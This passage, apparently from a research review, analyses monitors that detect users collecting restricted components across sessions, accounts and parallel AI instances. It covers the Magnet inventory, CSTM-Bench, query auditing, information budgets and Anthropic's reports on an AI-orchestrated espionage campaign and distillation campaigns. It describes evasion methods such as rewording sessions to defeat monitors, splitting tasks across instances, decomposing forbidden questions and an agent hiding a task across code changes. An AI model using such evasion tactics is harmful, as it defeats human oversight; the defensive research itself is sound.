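The actor now has three of the four components. A threshold of 75% raises the flag after session 5, while D is still missing. A threshold of 50% would have raised it after session 3, and a threshold of 100% would not raise it until the actor had D. If Magnet added up the entries instead, this actor's total would be four, the same as for someone who had collected the complete set or someone who had asked for A four times. The OR ignores repetition and gives the reviewer a specific finding to check, that the actor has A, B and C.

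The inventory keeps every mark permanently, including mistaken ones. Suppose the language model has a 1 in 200 chance of wrongly marking any given component in a harmless session. After 200 harmless sessions, each component has a 63% chance of a false mark. If the errors are independent, the user has a 53% chance of appearing to hold at least three of the four components. Removing old marks would limit this, but it would also help someone who collects the components slowly.

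The vectors take up very little space and contain no text, which is good for privacy. But they cover only the components that were on the list at the time. If experts later discover that E can replace D, the laboratory has to reread the old sessions, which it can do only if it kept the outputs.

For the detection test, Isak and Dressman assembled a balanced set of 336 scenarios, with negative cases drawn from real ChatGPT conversations and failed attack attempts. They compared Magnet with a session-bound judge and with a short list of the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of the listed components. All three used Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the table, precision is the share of flags that are correct, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Magnet's precision is calculated from its recall and F1.

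| Design | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session-bound judge | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| Short list of 20 messages | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | 95.5% | 84.0% |

Looking across sessions raised recall by at least 27 points, a large and believable gain. Recall was only three points higher with the inventory than with the short list. The percentages are consistent with a set of 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases, in which Magnet would have caught 126 attacks and the short list 121. A difference of five attacks is too small to establish that an inventory is the better design.

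The high precision depends on half of the scenarios being attacks. On the same reading of the figures, Magnet wrongly flagged 6 of the 168 harmless cases, or 3.6%. At that rate, if 20 of 10,000 users were collectors, only about 4% of its flags would be correct.

Isak and Dressman argue that a short list loses evidence when an attacker surrounds it with harmless sessions. Their own test doesn't support this, since all the detectors held up about equally well as harmless sessions were added. They also tested repetition. They took 100 attacks, copied one session of each up to 25 times and measured recall again:

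| Copies of one session | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | 59% | 70% | 64% | 71% | 44% | 43% |
| Magnet | 73% | 70% | 65% | 62% | 66% | 66% |

The short list equalled Magnet at five copies and beat it by nine points at 15. At 20 copies it fell far behind, which makes sense because 20 copies of one message can fill a list with 20 places. The earlier changes are harder to explain. Copying a session should not have raised the short list's recall from 59% to 70%, and Magnet's recall should not have changed at all, because the OR ignores repetition. The language model that fills in the vectors probably marks the same material differently on different occasions. If so, the middle of the table is mostly noise, and only the collapse at 20 copies is good evidence about the designs. A defender could try removing duplicates before choosing the 20 messages, which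 might prevent the collapse.

### CSTM-Bench and its 50-item memory

Magnet's test did not include a monitor that reads the full log. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compares a full-log reader with a session-bound judge and a bounded memory, which is another kind of short list. Its benchmark, CSTM-Bench, has 54 scenarios, made up of 26 attacks, 14 examples of ordinary work, and 14 examples of harmless work that resembles an attack, such as a long series of routine approvals followed by one more request. The agent in each scenario has a short written policy, and a violation is a breach of that policy. For example, a customer support assistant must never share credentials.

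Some attacks escalate gradually across sessions, some gather pieces that appear unrelated, and some pass sensitive information through a harmless-looking step such as a summary. In a few, the sessions are harmless separately but form an instruction to the monitor when joined into one log, which is a risk only for the full-log reader. An attack scenario averages about 26 messages, about four of which are harmful fragments.

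Azarafrooz also made a second version of the benchmark, in which Claude Opus 4.7 reworded the sessions that the session-bound judge had flagged. The rewording was meant to make each session acceptable on its own while keeping concrete traces such as file names and links. The harmless scenarios stayed the same.

The bounded memory has room for 50 items and decides what to keep without asking a language model about each message. Beforehand, a language model writes sample requests that comply with each agent's policy. The system turns every sample into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other, and fits a bell-shaped distribution to the results. It then gives each new message x a surprise score,

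s(x) = ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ is the centre of the compliant samples and Σ describes how they spread. The further a message lies from ordinary requests, the higher its score. If the score exceeds a threshold τ, the message enters the memory with weight s(x) − τ, and otherwise the memory ignores it. When there are more than 50 items, the system merges two similar ones and puts the text of the heavier one first. A language model then reads the remaining messages, heaviest first, and decides whether they amount to an attack.

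Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the final judgement in all three designs:

| Design | Attacks caught, original wording | Attacks caught, reworded | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, attack-like work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session-bound judge | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full-log reader | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| 50-item memory | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

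The session-bound judge lost nearly half its recall because the rewording was designed to defeat it. The full-log reader's loss is more informative because the rewording wasn't designed to defeat that reader. Even the longest log filled less than 15% of the model's context window, so lack of space doesn't explain the loss. Azarafrooz offers two explanations: the model accepted the reworded sessions' presentation of each step as authorised work, even though file names and links still connected the steps, and harmless messages diluted the evidence. In six of the reworded attacks, the session-bound judge still flagged at least one session, but the same model found nothing wrong when it read the entire log.

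The full-log reader caught five of the twelve attacks that the session-bound judge missed. A laboratory using both would therefore catch 19 of the 26 attacks, as many as the 50-item memory caught alone, but with many more false alarms. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* cites a related result by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026), who had an agent spread a hidden task over a series of code changes. Monitors that were only given more history missed the task, and only a monitor that tracked how suspicion built up caught it.

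The memory's fixed size probably had little to do with its success. The attack scenarios contain between 22 and 40 messages, so a memory with 50 slots never filled up and never had to merge anything. The advantage must have come from dropping routine messages, from sorting the rest by suspicion, or from the instructions to the model, which differed from those for the full log. Azarafrooz leaves open how much the instructions contributed. It is also unknown how the memory would perform over thousands of sessions, when it would have to merge constantly.

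These results are imprecise because there were only 26 attacks. Catching 19 is compatible with a true rate between about 54% and 86%, and catching 13 with one between about 32% and 68%. Azarafrooz advises readers to treat the figures only as indications of direction. The scenarios are synthetic, most involve stolen data or manipulated agents instead of forbidden research, and Claude models did both the rewording and the judging. The memory result also doesn't show that the alarm would come in time, because the model judged each scenario as a whole.

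CSTM-Bench also measures how much computation can be reused when the memory is consulted repeatedly. When a prompt begins exactly like an earlier one, the server running the language model can reuse its work on the shared beginning. The benchmark's serving-stability score is the share of the memory's items, counted from the top, that come before the first change since the previous check. If a new message enters a 50-item list at position 11, only the first ten items are reusable and the score is 0.2. The memory's average score was 0.444. Sorting by suspicion makes a low score likely, because a highly suspicious new message goes near the top and pushes down everything below it.

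Azarafrooz's combined score gives stability a weight of 30%, which puts the full-log reader ahead of the memory on the original wording, 0.868 to 0.775. But Azarafrooz did not measure the full-log reader's stability and counted it as a perfect 1. Azarafrooz regards the ranking as an artefact of this scoring and prefers to compare detection alone, where the memory scores higher. Magnet avoids the problem because its language model reads each session once and the rest is arithmetic on zeros and ones.

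### Stated intent or demonstrated capability

Azarafrooz and the designers of Magnet disagree about what a monitor should look at. Azarafrooz wants it to watch the prompts, where a user's intentions appear before anything has happened. The argument treats an attack as a chain in which the goal G shapes the prompts P, the prompts shape the execution E, and the execution leaves the logs L. If each link depends only on the one before it, a theorem called the data processing inequality gives

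I(G; P) ≥ I(G; E) ≥ I(G; L),

where I(X; Y) measures how much Y reveals about X. Nothing later in the chain can reveal more about the goal than the prompts did.

Isak and Dressman reply that users can write whatever they like in a prompt. Someone who wants A can easily claim to be a student, but the output is harder to disguise because it has to contain a usable A.

The inequality is correct on its assumptions, but it only concerns how much information an ideal reader could extract. If a collector words every request exactly as a student would, the prompts reveal almost nothing about the collector's goal, and neither does anything after them. The defender can still find out what the collector has obtained, but needs more than the prompts to establish this fully.

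Azarafrooz's own results also show that stated intent is fragile evidence, because rewording the prompts halved the recall of two designs. The paper cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which an AI agent carried out 80% to 90% of an intrusion after the attackers persuaded it, over many sessions, that it was doing authorised security testing. But the 50-item memory, which also reads only prompts, still caught 19 reworded attacks, so prompts retain some useful evidence.

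Magnet's test can't settle this question because none of its detectors read prompts alone. Even the session-bound judge received the model's full responses. The test mainly compares ways of combining evidence. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* made a more direct comparison, which favoured rating the agent's actions over rating overall intent, but it covered only single conversations.

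An inventory of what a user has obtained and a monitor of the user's intent make different mistakes. The inventory cannot distinguish a toxicologist from a collector if both have A, B and C. The intent monitor will miss a collector with a plausible story, but it can catch someone whose inventory is empty because every request for a forbidden result was refused. Isak and Dressman recommend keeping the two signals separate so that organisations can set their own threshold for each. That seems right, but for restricted results the inventory should usually carry more weight, because the restriction applies to what the system produces, whatever reason the user gives.

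### Several accounts and agents with memory

Magnet's test assumed that each attacker used one account. An attacker who split the work among several accounts would also split the inventory, and reassembling it would require a search across users like the one in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026).

Isak and Dressman also left out agents with persistent memory, because memory breaks their assumption that sessions are independent. CSTM-Bench includes attacks on stored memory, but a language model wrote each of its sessions separately, so no agent carried anything from one session to the next. This is a serious gap for monitoring AI research, because an agent on a long project needs its earlier notes and results.

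An inventory can miss a component that passes between users through shared memory. If one user's agent stores A there and another user's agent retrieves it, the second user has A without having asked for it. The tested version of Magnet would detect this only if A appeared in the assistant's output, because it did not read files or stored notes. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends treating memory as its own security boundary, with separate controls on writing, retention, retrieval and deletion. An inventory would need at least the records of writing and retrieval, linked to the users involved.

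Memory could also make a collector easier to catch. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) studies agents whose stored memories lead them into violations, and notes that an agent must retrieve a harmful memory before it can act on it. A monitor can therefore check what the agent has retrieved before the agent responds. The study concerns contaminated memories, but the same check could also work on people collecting components. If an agent retrieves A, B and C while a user is asking for D, all four are in one context before the agent answers, so even a monitor limited to a single session could detect them.

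## Deciding when separate pieces add up to a restricted result

A monitor with a complete record of what an actor has obtained still has to judge whether the pieces are enough, or nearly enough, for a restricted result. The usual approach is to list the dangerous combinations in advance. Decades ago, database researchers worked on a more exact method, which was to calculate what a set of permitted answers reveals when combined. The difficulties they met also matter for monitoring AI research.

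### Routes and distance

Suppose experts know two routes to a restricted result. One needs A, B and C, and the other needs D and E. The result therefore follows from

(A ∧ B ∧ C) ∨ (D ∧ E),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". An actor's distance from the result is the fewest components missing on any one route. If H is the set of components the actor holds and R₁, …, Rₘ are the routes, the distance is

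d(H) = min(|R₁ \ H|, …, |Rₘ \ H|),

where Rᵢ \ H means the components of route i that the actor lacks.

| Components held | Missing from A, B, C | Missing from D, E | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A, B and D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 2 | 0 |

An agent holding A, B and D is at distance 1 and can finish with either C or E. Refusing only C would not stop the agent, because it could ask for E.

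Distance is a crude measure because it ignores how many ways there are to finish and how hard the missing components are to get. Someone who holds only D has the same distance as the agent with A, B and D, even though that agent has two ways to finish. And if C takes years of laboratory work while E is a common computer program, the person with D is much closer to the result than someone with A and B. Isak and Dressman suggest that future work could have experts give harder components more weight.

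The experts must also decide what counts as a component. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, write a forbidden text w as

w = S(e₁, …, eₙ),

where e₁, …, eₙ are permitted pieces and S is the structure that combines them. Any text breaks down this way, ultimately into letters, which every useful model must be free to output. Collecting the letters gains a person nothing, because arranging them correctly requires knowing the text already. A list that divides a result too finely would therefore put everyone at distance zero. The knowledge of how to combine the pieces may be the most important component, and it belongs on the list too, since a user may be able to get it from the model.

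### Why harmless projects come close

Suppose 10,000 harmless projects each have a 5% chance of needing any given component, independently of the others. About 1,040 will come within one component of the result, including 26 that will complete a route. Of the 1,040, 975 are included because they need D or E, the two components of the shorter route. In practice, needs aren't independent, because a laboratory that studies a toxin usually wants several things related to it. The number of harmless projects that complete a route could therefore be much higher than 26.

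A monitor could flag everyone at distance 1, or it could wait and stop only the request that would complete a route. Waiting would interrupt 26 harmless projects instead of sending 1,040 to a reviewer. However, a collector could then finish if the monitor missed a single component. If the monitor recognises each component 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will stop 81% of the collectors on the route through D and E but only 73% of those on the route through A, B and C.

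A laboratory could combine the two approaches by watching actors at distance 1 more closely without restricting them. Even at distance 0, a person has to review the case, because a harmless project can need D and E for reasons unrelated to the restricted result.

### Routes missing from the list

Suppose that A and F together also produce the result, but none of the experts noticed. According to the list, an actor holding A and F is still two components away, when it already has everything it needs. Adding a working route to the list can reduce an actor's measured distance but never increase it. So if every listed route works, an incomplete list can make an actor look further from the result than it is, but never closer.

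Isak and Dressman acknowledge that Magnet's expert-written list has this weakness, and compare the list to security software that recognises only known attacks. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* argues more broadly that any written safety policy is incomplete because nobody can know every harmful aim in advance. It adds that benchmark scores probably overstate real safety, since real adversaries can invent attacks that a fixed set of tests doesn't include.

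Unlisted routes are a particular problem for research systems, which are built to find things people have not thought of. OpenAI built its trajectory monitor for a model that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A model with that ability could plausibly find a combination that the people who wrote a list had missed.

Another model could search for missing routes before the research agent finds them. Checking every combination is impractical, however, because there are about 41 billion ways to choose four components from 1,000. Glukhov and colleagues noted that even if a model were limited to a fixed table of approved questions and answers, the provider could in principle check all the combinations, but doing so might be impractical. Nuclear inspectors also analyse the routes a state could take to a weapon, but they have far fewer to consider because of physical constraints.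 A successful search would yield a catalogue of ways to produce restricted results, which the laboratory would then have to protect.

US classification policy has a rule for combinations of information that doesn't require a list of them. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a further connection that the separate items do not, and if that connection itself meets the standard for classification. The number of items doesn't matter, so even two can be enough. But the rule provides no method for recognising such a connection, so officials have to rely on their own expertise.

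A language model could apply the same test to everything an actor holds and might detect that A and F belong together. Azarafrooz's full-log reader comes closest to testing this idea. It assessed whole histories without a list of components and missed half of the reworded attacks. Such a model could supplement a list, but this result gives little reason to rely on it alone.

### Calculating what answers reveal

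For some databases, auditors can define exactly when separate answers combine to reveal a restricted one. Suppose a company lets analysts request total salaries but never one person's salary. An analyst asks for the total for a ten-person team, which is $800,000, and then for the total without the manager, which is $690,000. The company permits both queries, but subtracting the second total from the first shows that the manager earns $110,000.

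A query auditor tries to prevent this by comparing each new query with the earlier ones. Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, distinguish offline auditing, which looks for disclosures in a finished set of answers, from online auditing, which decides whether to answer each query as it arrives. Only online auditing can prevent a disclosure. In both, the answers reveal a person's value if that value is the same in every database consistent with the answers.

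What the analyst already knows can change the outcome. Suppose w, x, y and z record whether four people have a disease, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the analyst learns that

x + y + w = 1,
y + z = 1,
x + z = 1.

The equations have only one solution because each variable must be 0 or 1. If the variables could be any real numbers, many solutions would fit. The last two equations imply that x and y are equal. If both were 1, w would have to be −1, so both must be 0, which makes w and z equal to 1. The analyst could work out four diagnoses from three totals by knowing that each diagnosis was yes or no. A monitor of AI research faces the same difficulty when a user's expertise or outside data make an incomplete set of components sufficient for a restricted result.

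Exact auditing can also take far too long. An auditor can show that the answers don't reveal a person's value by finding two databases that match the answers but differ in that value. Showing that the answers do reveal it requires ruling out every alternative, and 100 yes-or-no values allow about 10³⁰ possible databases. Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan showed that auditing totals of such values is coNP-complete, so no efficient method works in every case unless P = NP. Jonsson and Krokhin (2008) extended the analysis to other statistical queries on data with finitely many possible values. They identified every class that an auditor can check efficiently and showed that all the rest are coNP-complete, assuming a conjecture about a related family of problems.

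Some types of query are much easier. Suppose an analyst asks for maximum values instead of totals. The maximum for persons 1 and 2 is 9, and the maximum for persons 1 and 3 is 4. Person 1's value is therefore at most 4, so person 2's must be 9. The analyst can't tell whether person 1 or person 3 has the value 4. In general, each person's upper limit is the lowest maximum among the queries that include them. A maximum reveals a person's value exactly when it sets the upper limit for that person and nobody else.

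When exact auditing is too slow, an auditor can use a simpler, stricter test. Shmatikov describes one for yes-or-no values. If everyone has a partner with the opposite value who appears in exactly the same queries, swapping the partners' values leaves every total unchanged, so the totals can't reveal anyone's value. An auditor that answers only when this condition holds prevents such disclosures, but it also refuses many harmless queries.

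Research has no equations that specify what a dataset, a program and a design produce together, so these results don't transfer directly. They do show that judging a combination may be impractical even with complete information about every answer. Even a single component can be hard to judge if it is a program. Glukhov and colleagues cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide from a program's code whether its behaviour belongs to a forbidden class. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but point to malware detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice. Calculating distance from a route list is easy by comparison, because the experts did the difficult work when they wrote the list.

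### When a refusal gives away the answer

Refusing a query can itself disclose the secret. In an example that Shmatikov credits to the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim, a user asks for the sum of three people's numbers and gets 15. The user then asks for the largest of the three, and the auditor refuses. The auditor could safely give any answer above 5, because the user would not know which person had that number. It would need to refuse only if the answer were 5, since all three numbers would then have to be 5. The user can therefore infer all three numbers from the refusal.

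Users can also combine refusals with later answers. Suppose each number lies between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let anyone learn a number to within 1. It refuses to give the sum of d₁ and d₂, so the user can infer that both are very close to 0 or both very close to 100. It then reports that d₂ and d₃ add up to 50. This means d₂ can't be near 100, so d₁ and d₂ lie between 0 and 1, and d₃ lies between 49 and 50. The auditor checked the later query against earlier answers but did not account for what its refusal had revealed.

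Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed a remedy. A simulatable auditor decides whether to answer a new query using only that query and the earlier queries and answers, without looking at the new query's true answer. The user has the same information and could predict the decision, so a refusal reveals nothing more about the data. In the example with the sum of 15, this auditor would have to refuse the maximum query whatever the three numbers were, because 5 is a possible answer. The auditor protects the data by refusing many queries whose actual answers would have been harmless.

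*Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* applies a similar idea to probabilities. The system tracks how likely the user considers each possible secret, and refuses a query if the answer could reveal too much under any of them. For example, a user might ask on day 260 of the year whether someone's birthday falls within the next seven days. A "yes" leaves seven candidates. If the answer to the same question on day 261 is "no", the birthday must be day 260. The system can track this history precisely in a small example, but doing so becomes impractical with many possible secrets and complex sequences of queries. The method in *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* accounts for what earlier refusals revealed when it evaluates a new query.

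A route list can leak in the same way. If other users can get E but someone who holds D cannot, the refusal suggests that D and E belong to the same route. Simulatable auditing doesn't directly solve this, because a database auditor can publish its rules and keep only the data secret, while a research monitor's rules may themselves be secret.

The defender could refuse E to everyone, so that the decision reveals nothing about D, but many harmless users would lose access. It could also refuse a wider group of related components, or have a person review the request before deciding. Anthropic's original limits on AI development avoided visible refusals by secretly making the model less effective, but the company made the limits visible after criticism.

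### Information budgets

Organisations first tried to protect people by removing names from datasets, but others could combine the remaining data to identify them. Differential privacy dealt with such combinations by limiting how much any one person's data could influence the published results. It adds random noise to all answers and limits how much they can reveal in total, rather than trying to decide which answers are safe. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, recommend this history as a lesson for AI safety.

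A method M is ε-differentially private if, for any databases x and x′ that differ in one person's record and any set of outputs S,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

A small ε means that the answers look almost the same whichever record the database contains. The guarantees also combine in a known way. If each of k answers has a cost of ε, the basic composition formula limits the total to

ε_total = kε.

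For 100 steps at 0.1 each, the total is 10. The advanced formula, which Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan published in 2010, is often lower:

ε_total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1),

where δ is a small allowance for cases in which the bound fails. With δ = 0.00001, the same 100 steps give 4.80 + 1.05, or about 5.85. One answer can change the odds between two possible records by a factor of at most about 1.1. After 100 answers, the limit is about 22,000 under the basic formula and about 350 under the advanced one, apart from the allowance.

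In differential privacy, an answer's ε, such as 0.1, comes from the noise added to it. A research agent usually receives exact data and working code, so a laboratory would have no basis for counting each research step as 0.1 and stopping the agent when its total reaches 10. If an exact answer would differ between two possible databases, no finite ε describes it. Adding enough noise to make ε finite could make the research useless.

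Asking a noisy database the same question many times reveals more because the random errors average out, so the budget correctly counts every answer. But a second copy of component A usually gives an agent nothing new, and the budget would still count it. Meanwhile, an agent that needed only D and E could finish after two steps with 98% of its budget unused.

Differential privacy also protects records that already exist in a database, but a research agent can create a result that no database contains. It may reach a restricted design from public facts through calculation and experiment, without extracting any secret. A mathematical proof is an even clearer case, because the axioms already determine whether the theorem is true. An ideal reasoner therefore gains no information from the proof, though a real researcher may gain a great deal. An information budget cannot measure the work needed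 to turn known facts into a usable result.

Budgets make more sense when the agent could extract an existing secret, such as a restricted dataset or a model's hidden instructions. *Bits Leaked per Query* measures how much of this information language models disclose and derives that the minimum number of queries an attack needs is inversely proportional to the information each query reveals. If every answer reveals a hundredth of a bit, learning ten bits takes at least 1,000 answers.

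### Leakage through permitted answers

Glukhov and colleagues have studied the same problem for language models in two papers. In the 2023 paper, they argue that filters cannot guarantee safety without severely limiting a model's usefulness. A filter can ensure that every output is acceptable on its own, but the user can combine outputs from separate sessions. Even a model permitted only two different outputs could eventually communicate a forbidden text, assuming it can follow the necessary instructions and no filter blocks them.

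Glukhov and colleagues call filtering against combinations futile in most cases because the filter has no information about the other pieces or how they fit together. A stateful monitor can have at least some of that information. The researchers say that global methods, which consider several sources of information, would remain vulnerable to combined outputs, but they don't analyse these methods in detail. Their result is therefore strong evidence that separate checks can't provide guarantees, but much weaker evidence against cumulative monitoring. They recommend established security measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

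The 2025 paper measures how much permitted answers help someone reach a restricted conclusion. If p₀ is the person's confidence in the correct answer beforehand and p₁ is their confidence afterwards, the leakage is

p₁ × ln(p₁/p₀).

Raising confidence from 10% to 90% gives a leakage of about 1.98. Raising it from 0.1% to 0.9% is also a ninefold increase, but the leakage is only about 0.02, because the person still has almost no idea what the answer is.

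To test the measure, Glukhov and colleagues assembled 744 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that safety filters had flagged. A small model could ask a larger, filtered model up to six questions before answering. Splitting the problem into harmless-looking questions triggered the filters less often than a standard jailbreak, which tries to make a model break its rules, and gave the small model more information on average. Splitting also still worked on a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained to forget hazardous knowledge, although that training had cut the model's own score on the full question set from 66% to 37.5%. It often failed when a question asked for a single fact, because there was nothing useful to divide. The models date from 2024, and answering a multiple-choice question is much easier than producing a working design.

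Glukhov and colleagues then ask what a defence would have to guarantee. If it limits the expected leakage from each answer to ε, the total over k answers is at most

kε + Σ I(aⱼ; a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁ | T), summed from j = 2 to k,

where aⱼ is the j-th question and its answer, and T is the true answer to the restricted question. I measures how strongly each new exchange depends on the earlier ones once T is fixed. If there is no such dependence, 100 answers at 0.1 each leak at most 10, as in basic composition.

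The extra term matters when pieces are useful only together. Suppose a secret is 1 if two coin tosses differ and 0 if they match. Measured by ordinary mutual information, each toss alone leaks zero bits about the secret, but the pair leaks one bit, which is the entire secret. All of that bit comes from the extra term, so a monitor that only added up the leakage of single answers would report zero for someone who had both tosses.

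To keep ε small, Glukhov and colleagues propose a defence called randomised response. It returns the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty reply. They set

t = min(ε/L, 1),

where L is the most that one unprotected answer could leak in expectation. If the safe replies are worthless to honest users, the model's usefulness also falls to a fraction t of what it was, wherever the defence applies.

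This method severely limits how many requests the model can answer. If L is 1 and ε is 0.1, the model answers only 10% of requests, but the limit on the total leak over 100 requests is still 10, ten times what one unprotected answer could leak. Holding the total to 1 would require t = 0.01, so the model would answer one request in a hundred. Even this assumes the extra term is zero.

They also derive a limit for any defence that keeps the leakage from one answer below ε. An honest user can gain at most ε plus two other amounts of information: what someone who knew the restricted answer would still not know about the user's subject, and how much the reply would increase an adversary's confidence in permitted conclusions. The limit is high when the user's subject has little to do with the restricted one. It is low for a toxicologist who needs almost exactly the knowledge that the defence withholds,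 so the defence must also remove most of the information that would be useful to them.

This trade-off concerns defences that treat each interaction separately. Glukhov and colleagues assume that the user can work in independent sessions, so the defence can't adapt to earlier ones. A monitor that remembers what each user has obtained could answer a student's request for D and refuse the same request from someone who already has E. The paper's proofs don't rule this out, but the monitor must be able to connect the requests for D and E.

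## Finding fragments spread across parallel instances

If an actor requests D and E through different accounts, a monitor has to connect the two requests without a shared history. Anthropic has published detailed reports of doing this with real users.

### Campaigns that Anthropic uncovered

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used its models against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers built software around Claude Code that divided each intrusion into technical tasks, handed them to separate instances, and gathered the results from many sessions. Because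 the software kept track of the plan and each task looked legitimate in isolation, an instance could do its part without seeing the malicious purpose.

Anthropic says it detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is far too fast for a person. Investigators then spent ten days working out how far it extended, and banned accounts as they found them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic as combining evidence from separate sessions. It seems that heavy activity prompted the investigation and that investigators combined much of the evidence afterwards. This would not work against someone who needs only four ordinary answers, because four requests are not unusual activity.

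Anthropic has found many more coordinated accounts while investigating attempts to copy its models by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger model's answers. Companies routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic treats covert, large-scale copying of Claude as a violation of its terms. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, February 2026) reports that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One typical prompt, which any customer might send, asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. It became evidence of copying when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

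Anthropic connected the accounts largely through evidence outside the text of the prompts, such as IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. Other companies had also seen some of the same actors on their services. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

The campaigns have since grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to the Chinese company Alibaba. This traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

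At that peak, Alibaba's accounts each averaged about 850 exchanges per day, which a simple volume limit might have caught. Anthropic also found a Xiaomi campaign that sent more than 400,000 requests through more than 1,500 accounts in 20 days. That is about 13 requests per account per day, no more than many ordinary users send, so Xiaomi's accounts would have been much harder to notice one at a time.

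Banning individual accounts achieved little. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a single account could serve several actors. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them together. It can also require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of abuse.

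Reading the requests more closely would not always have helped. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers for training. The customers had written those requests for their own purposes, so nothing in the text showed that the answers would be used for training.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) examines how well a provider could detect model copying from the requests alone. Such a monitor detects many accounts shifting to the same topics together, but a customer who tests a model from ten accounts produces the same pattern. Coordination in harmless traffic also doubled between two periods of the same log, so a threshold that worked well in one period could produce many more false alarms in the next.

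Anthropic's figures cover only the campaigns it found, so we can't use them to work out what share it missed. Copying a model is also relatively easy to detect, since it takes hundreds of thousands of answers or more. Someone seeking a restricted result might need only four answers, and the monitor would have to connect them by subject.

### Grouping similar requests as they arrive

The monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built tries to make such connections quickly enough to refuse a request before the model answers it. It works in five steps:

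1. A session-bound judge reads the request along with the conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. The monitor converts the same text into an embedding, e, as CSTM-Bench's bounded memory does.
3. The monitor compares e with the centre cⱼ of every existing cluster, which is a group of earlier requests on similar matters from any account. It chooses the cluster with the highest similarity, ⟨e, cⱼ⟩. If even that similarity is too low, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise the request joins the cluster and moves its centre slightly.
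4. The cluster stores its suspicious requests in order of their scores and discards duplicates.
5. A second judge, also a language model, reads the new request beside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to refuse it. The monitor takes this step only if the new request is fairly suspicious itself or the cluster has gathered enough evidence from other sessions.

A cluster has enough evidence when its k highest scores add up to more than a set threshold and at least k earlier requests each exceed a minimum score. Suppose k is 3, the threshold is 1.2 and the minimum is 0.3. Three accounts request A, B and C, which score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4. No single score is high enough to justify a refusal, but together they add up to 1.3. When a fourth account requests D, the second judge therefore sees D alongside A, B and C.

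The judge is instructed to give more weight to related evidence from different sessions than to repetition within one session. It is also instructed not to refuse a request merely for mentioning software vulnerabilities, because security professionals mention them all the time.

The example works only if each fragment looks at least slightly suspicious and all of them land in the same cluster or in closely related ones. A research collector's fragments might not meet these conditions. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues argue that the parts of a cyberattack share subtle features because they all serve the same attack. This is plausible when every part concerns the same target system, but a dataset on proteins and a program for analysing images could contribute to the same restricted result and share little vocabulary.

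Speed is the reason for comparing requests with cluster centres. The cost of processing request t is

Tₜ = O(1) + O(dMₜ + Mₜ log Mₜ) + qₜC,

where O( ) describes how a cost grows and ignores constant factors. The O(1) term is the session-bound judge, whose cost doesn't depend on how many other users there are. Mₜ is the number of clusters and d is the length of an embedding, so dMₜ is the work of comparing the request with every cluster centre. Sorting the resulting similarities takes Mₜ log Mₜ. C is the cost of the second judge, and qₜ is 1 if the monitor calls it and 0 if it doesn't.

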